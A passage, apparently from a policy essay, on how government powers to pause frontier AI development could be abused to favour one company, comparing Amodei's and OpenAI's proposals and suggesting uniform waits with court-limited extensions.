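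Finally, a government could abuse the power to pause. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules could let it slow every company except a favourite. The agency in Amodei's plan could do this by making some companies wait longer than others. OpenAI's proposal avoids the problem by giving governments no specific role, but companies would then police themselves. Legislators could instead require the same wait for every company above a published threshold, and make any extension expire unless a court approved it within days. If a year's worth of progress took five weeks, a court that took a year would rule after about ten years' worth.
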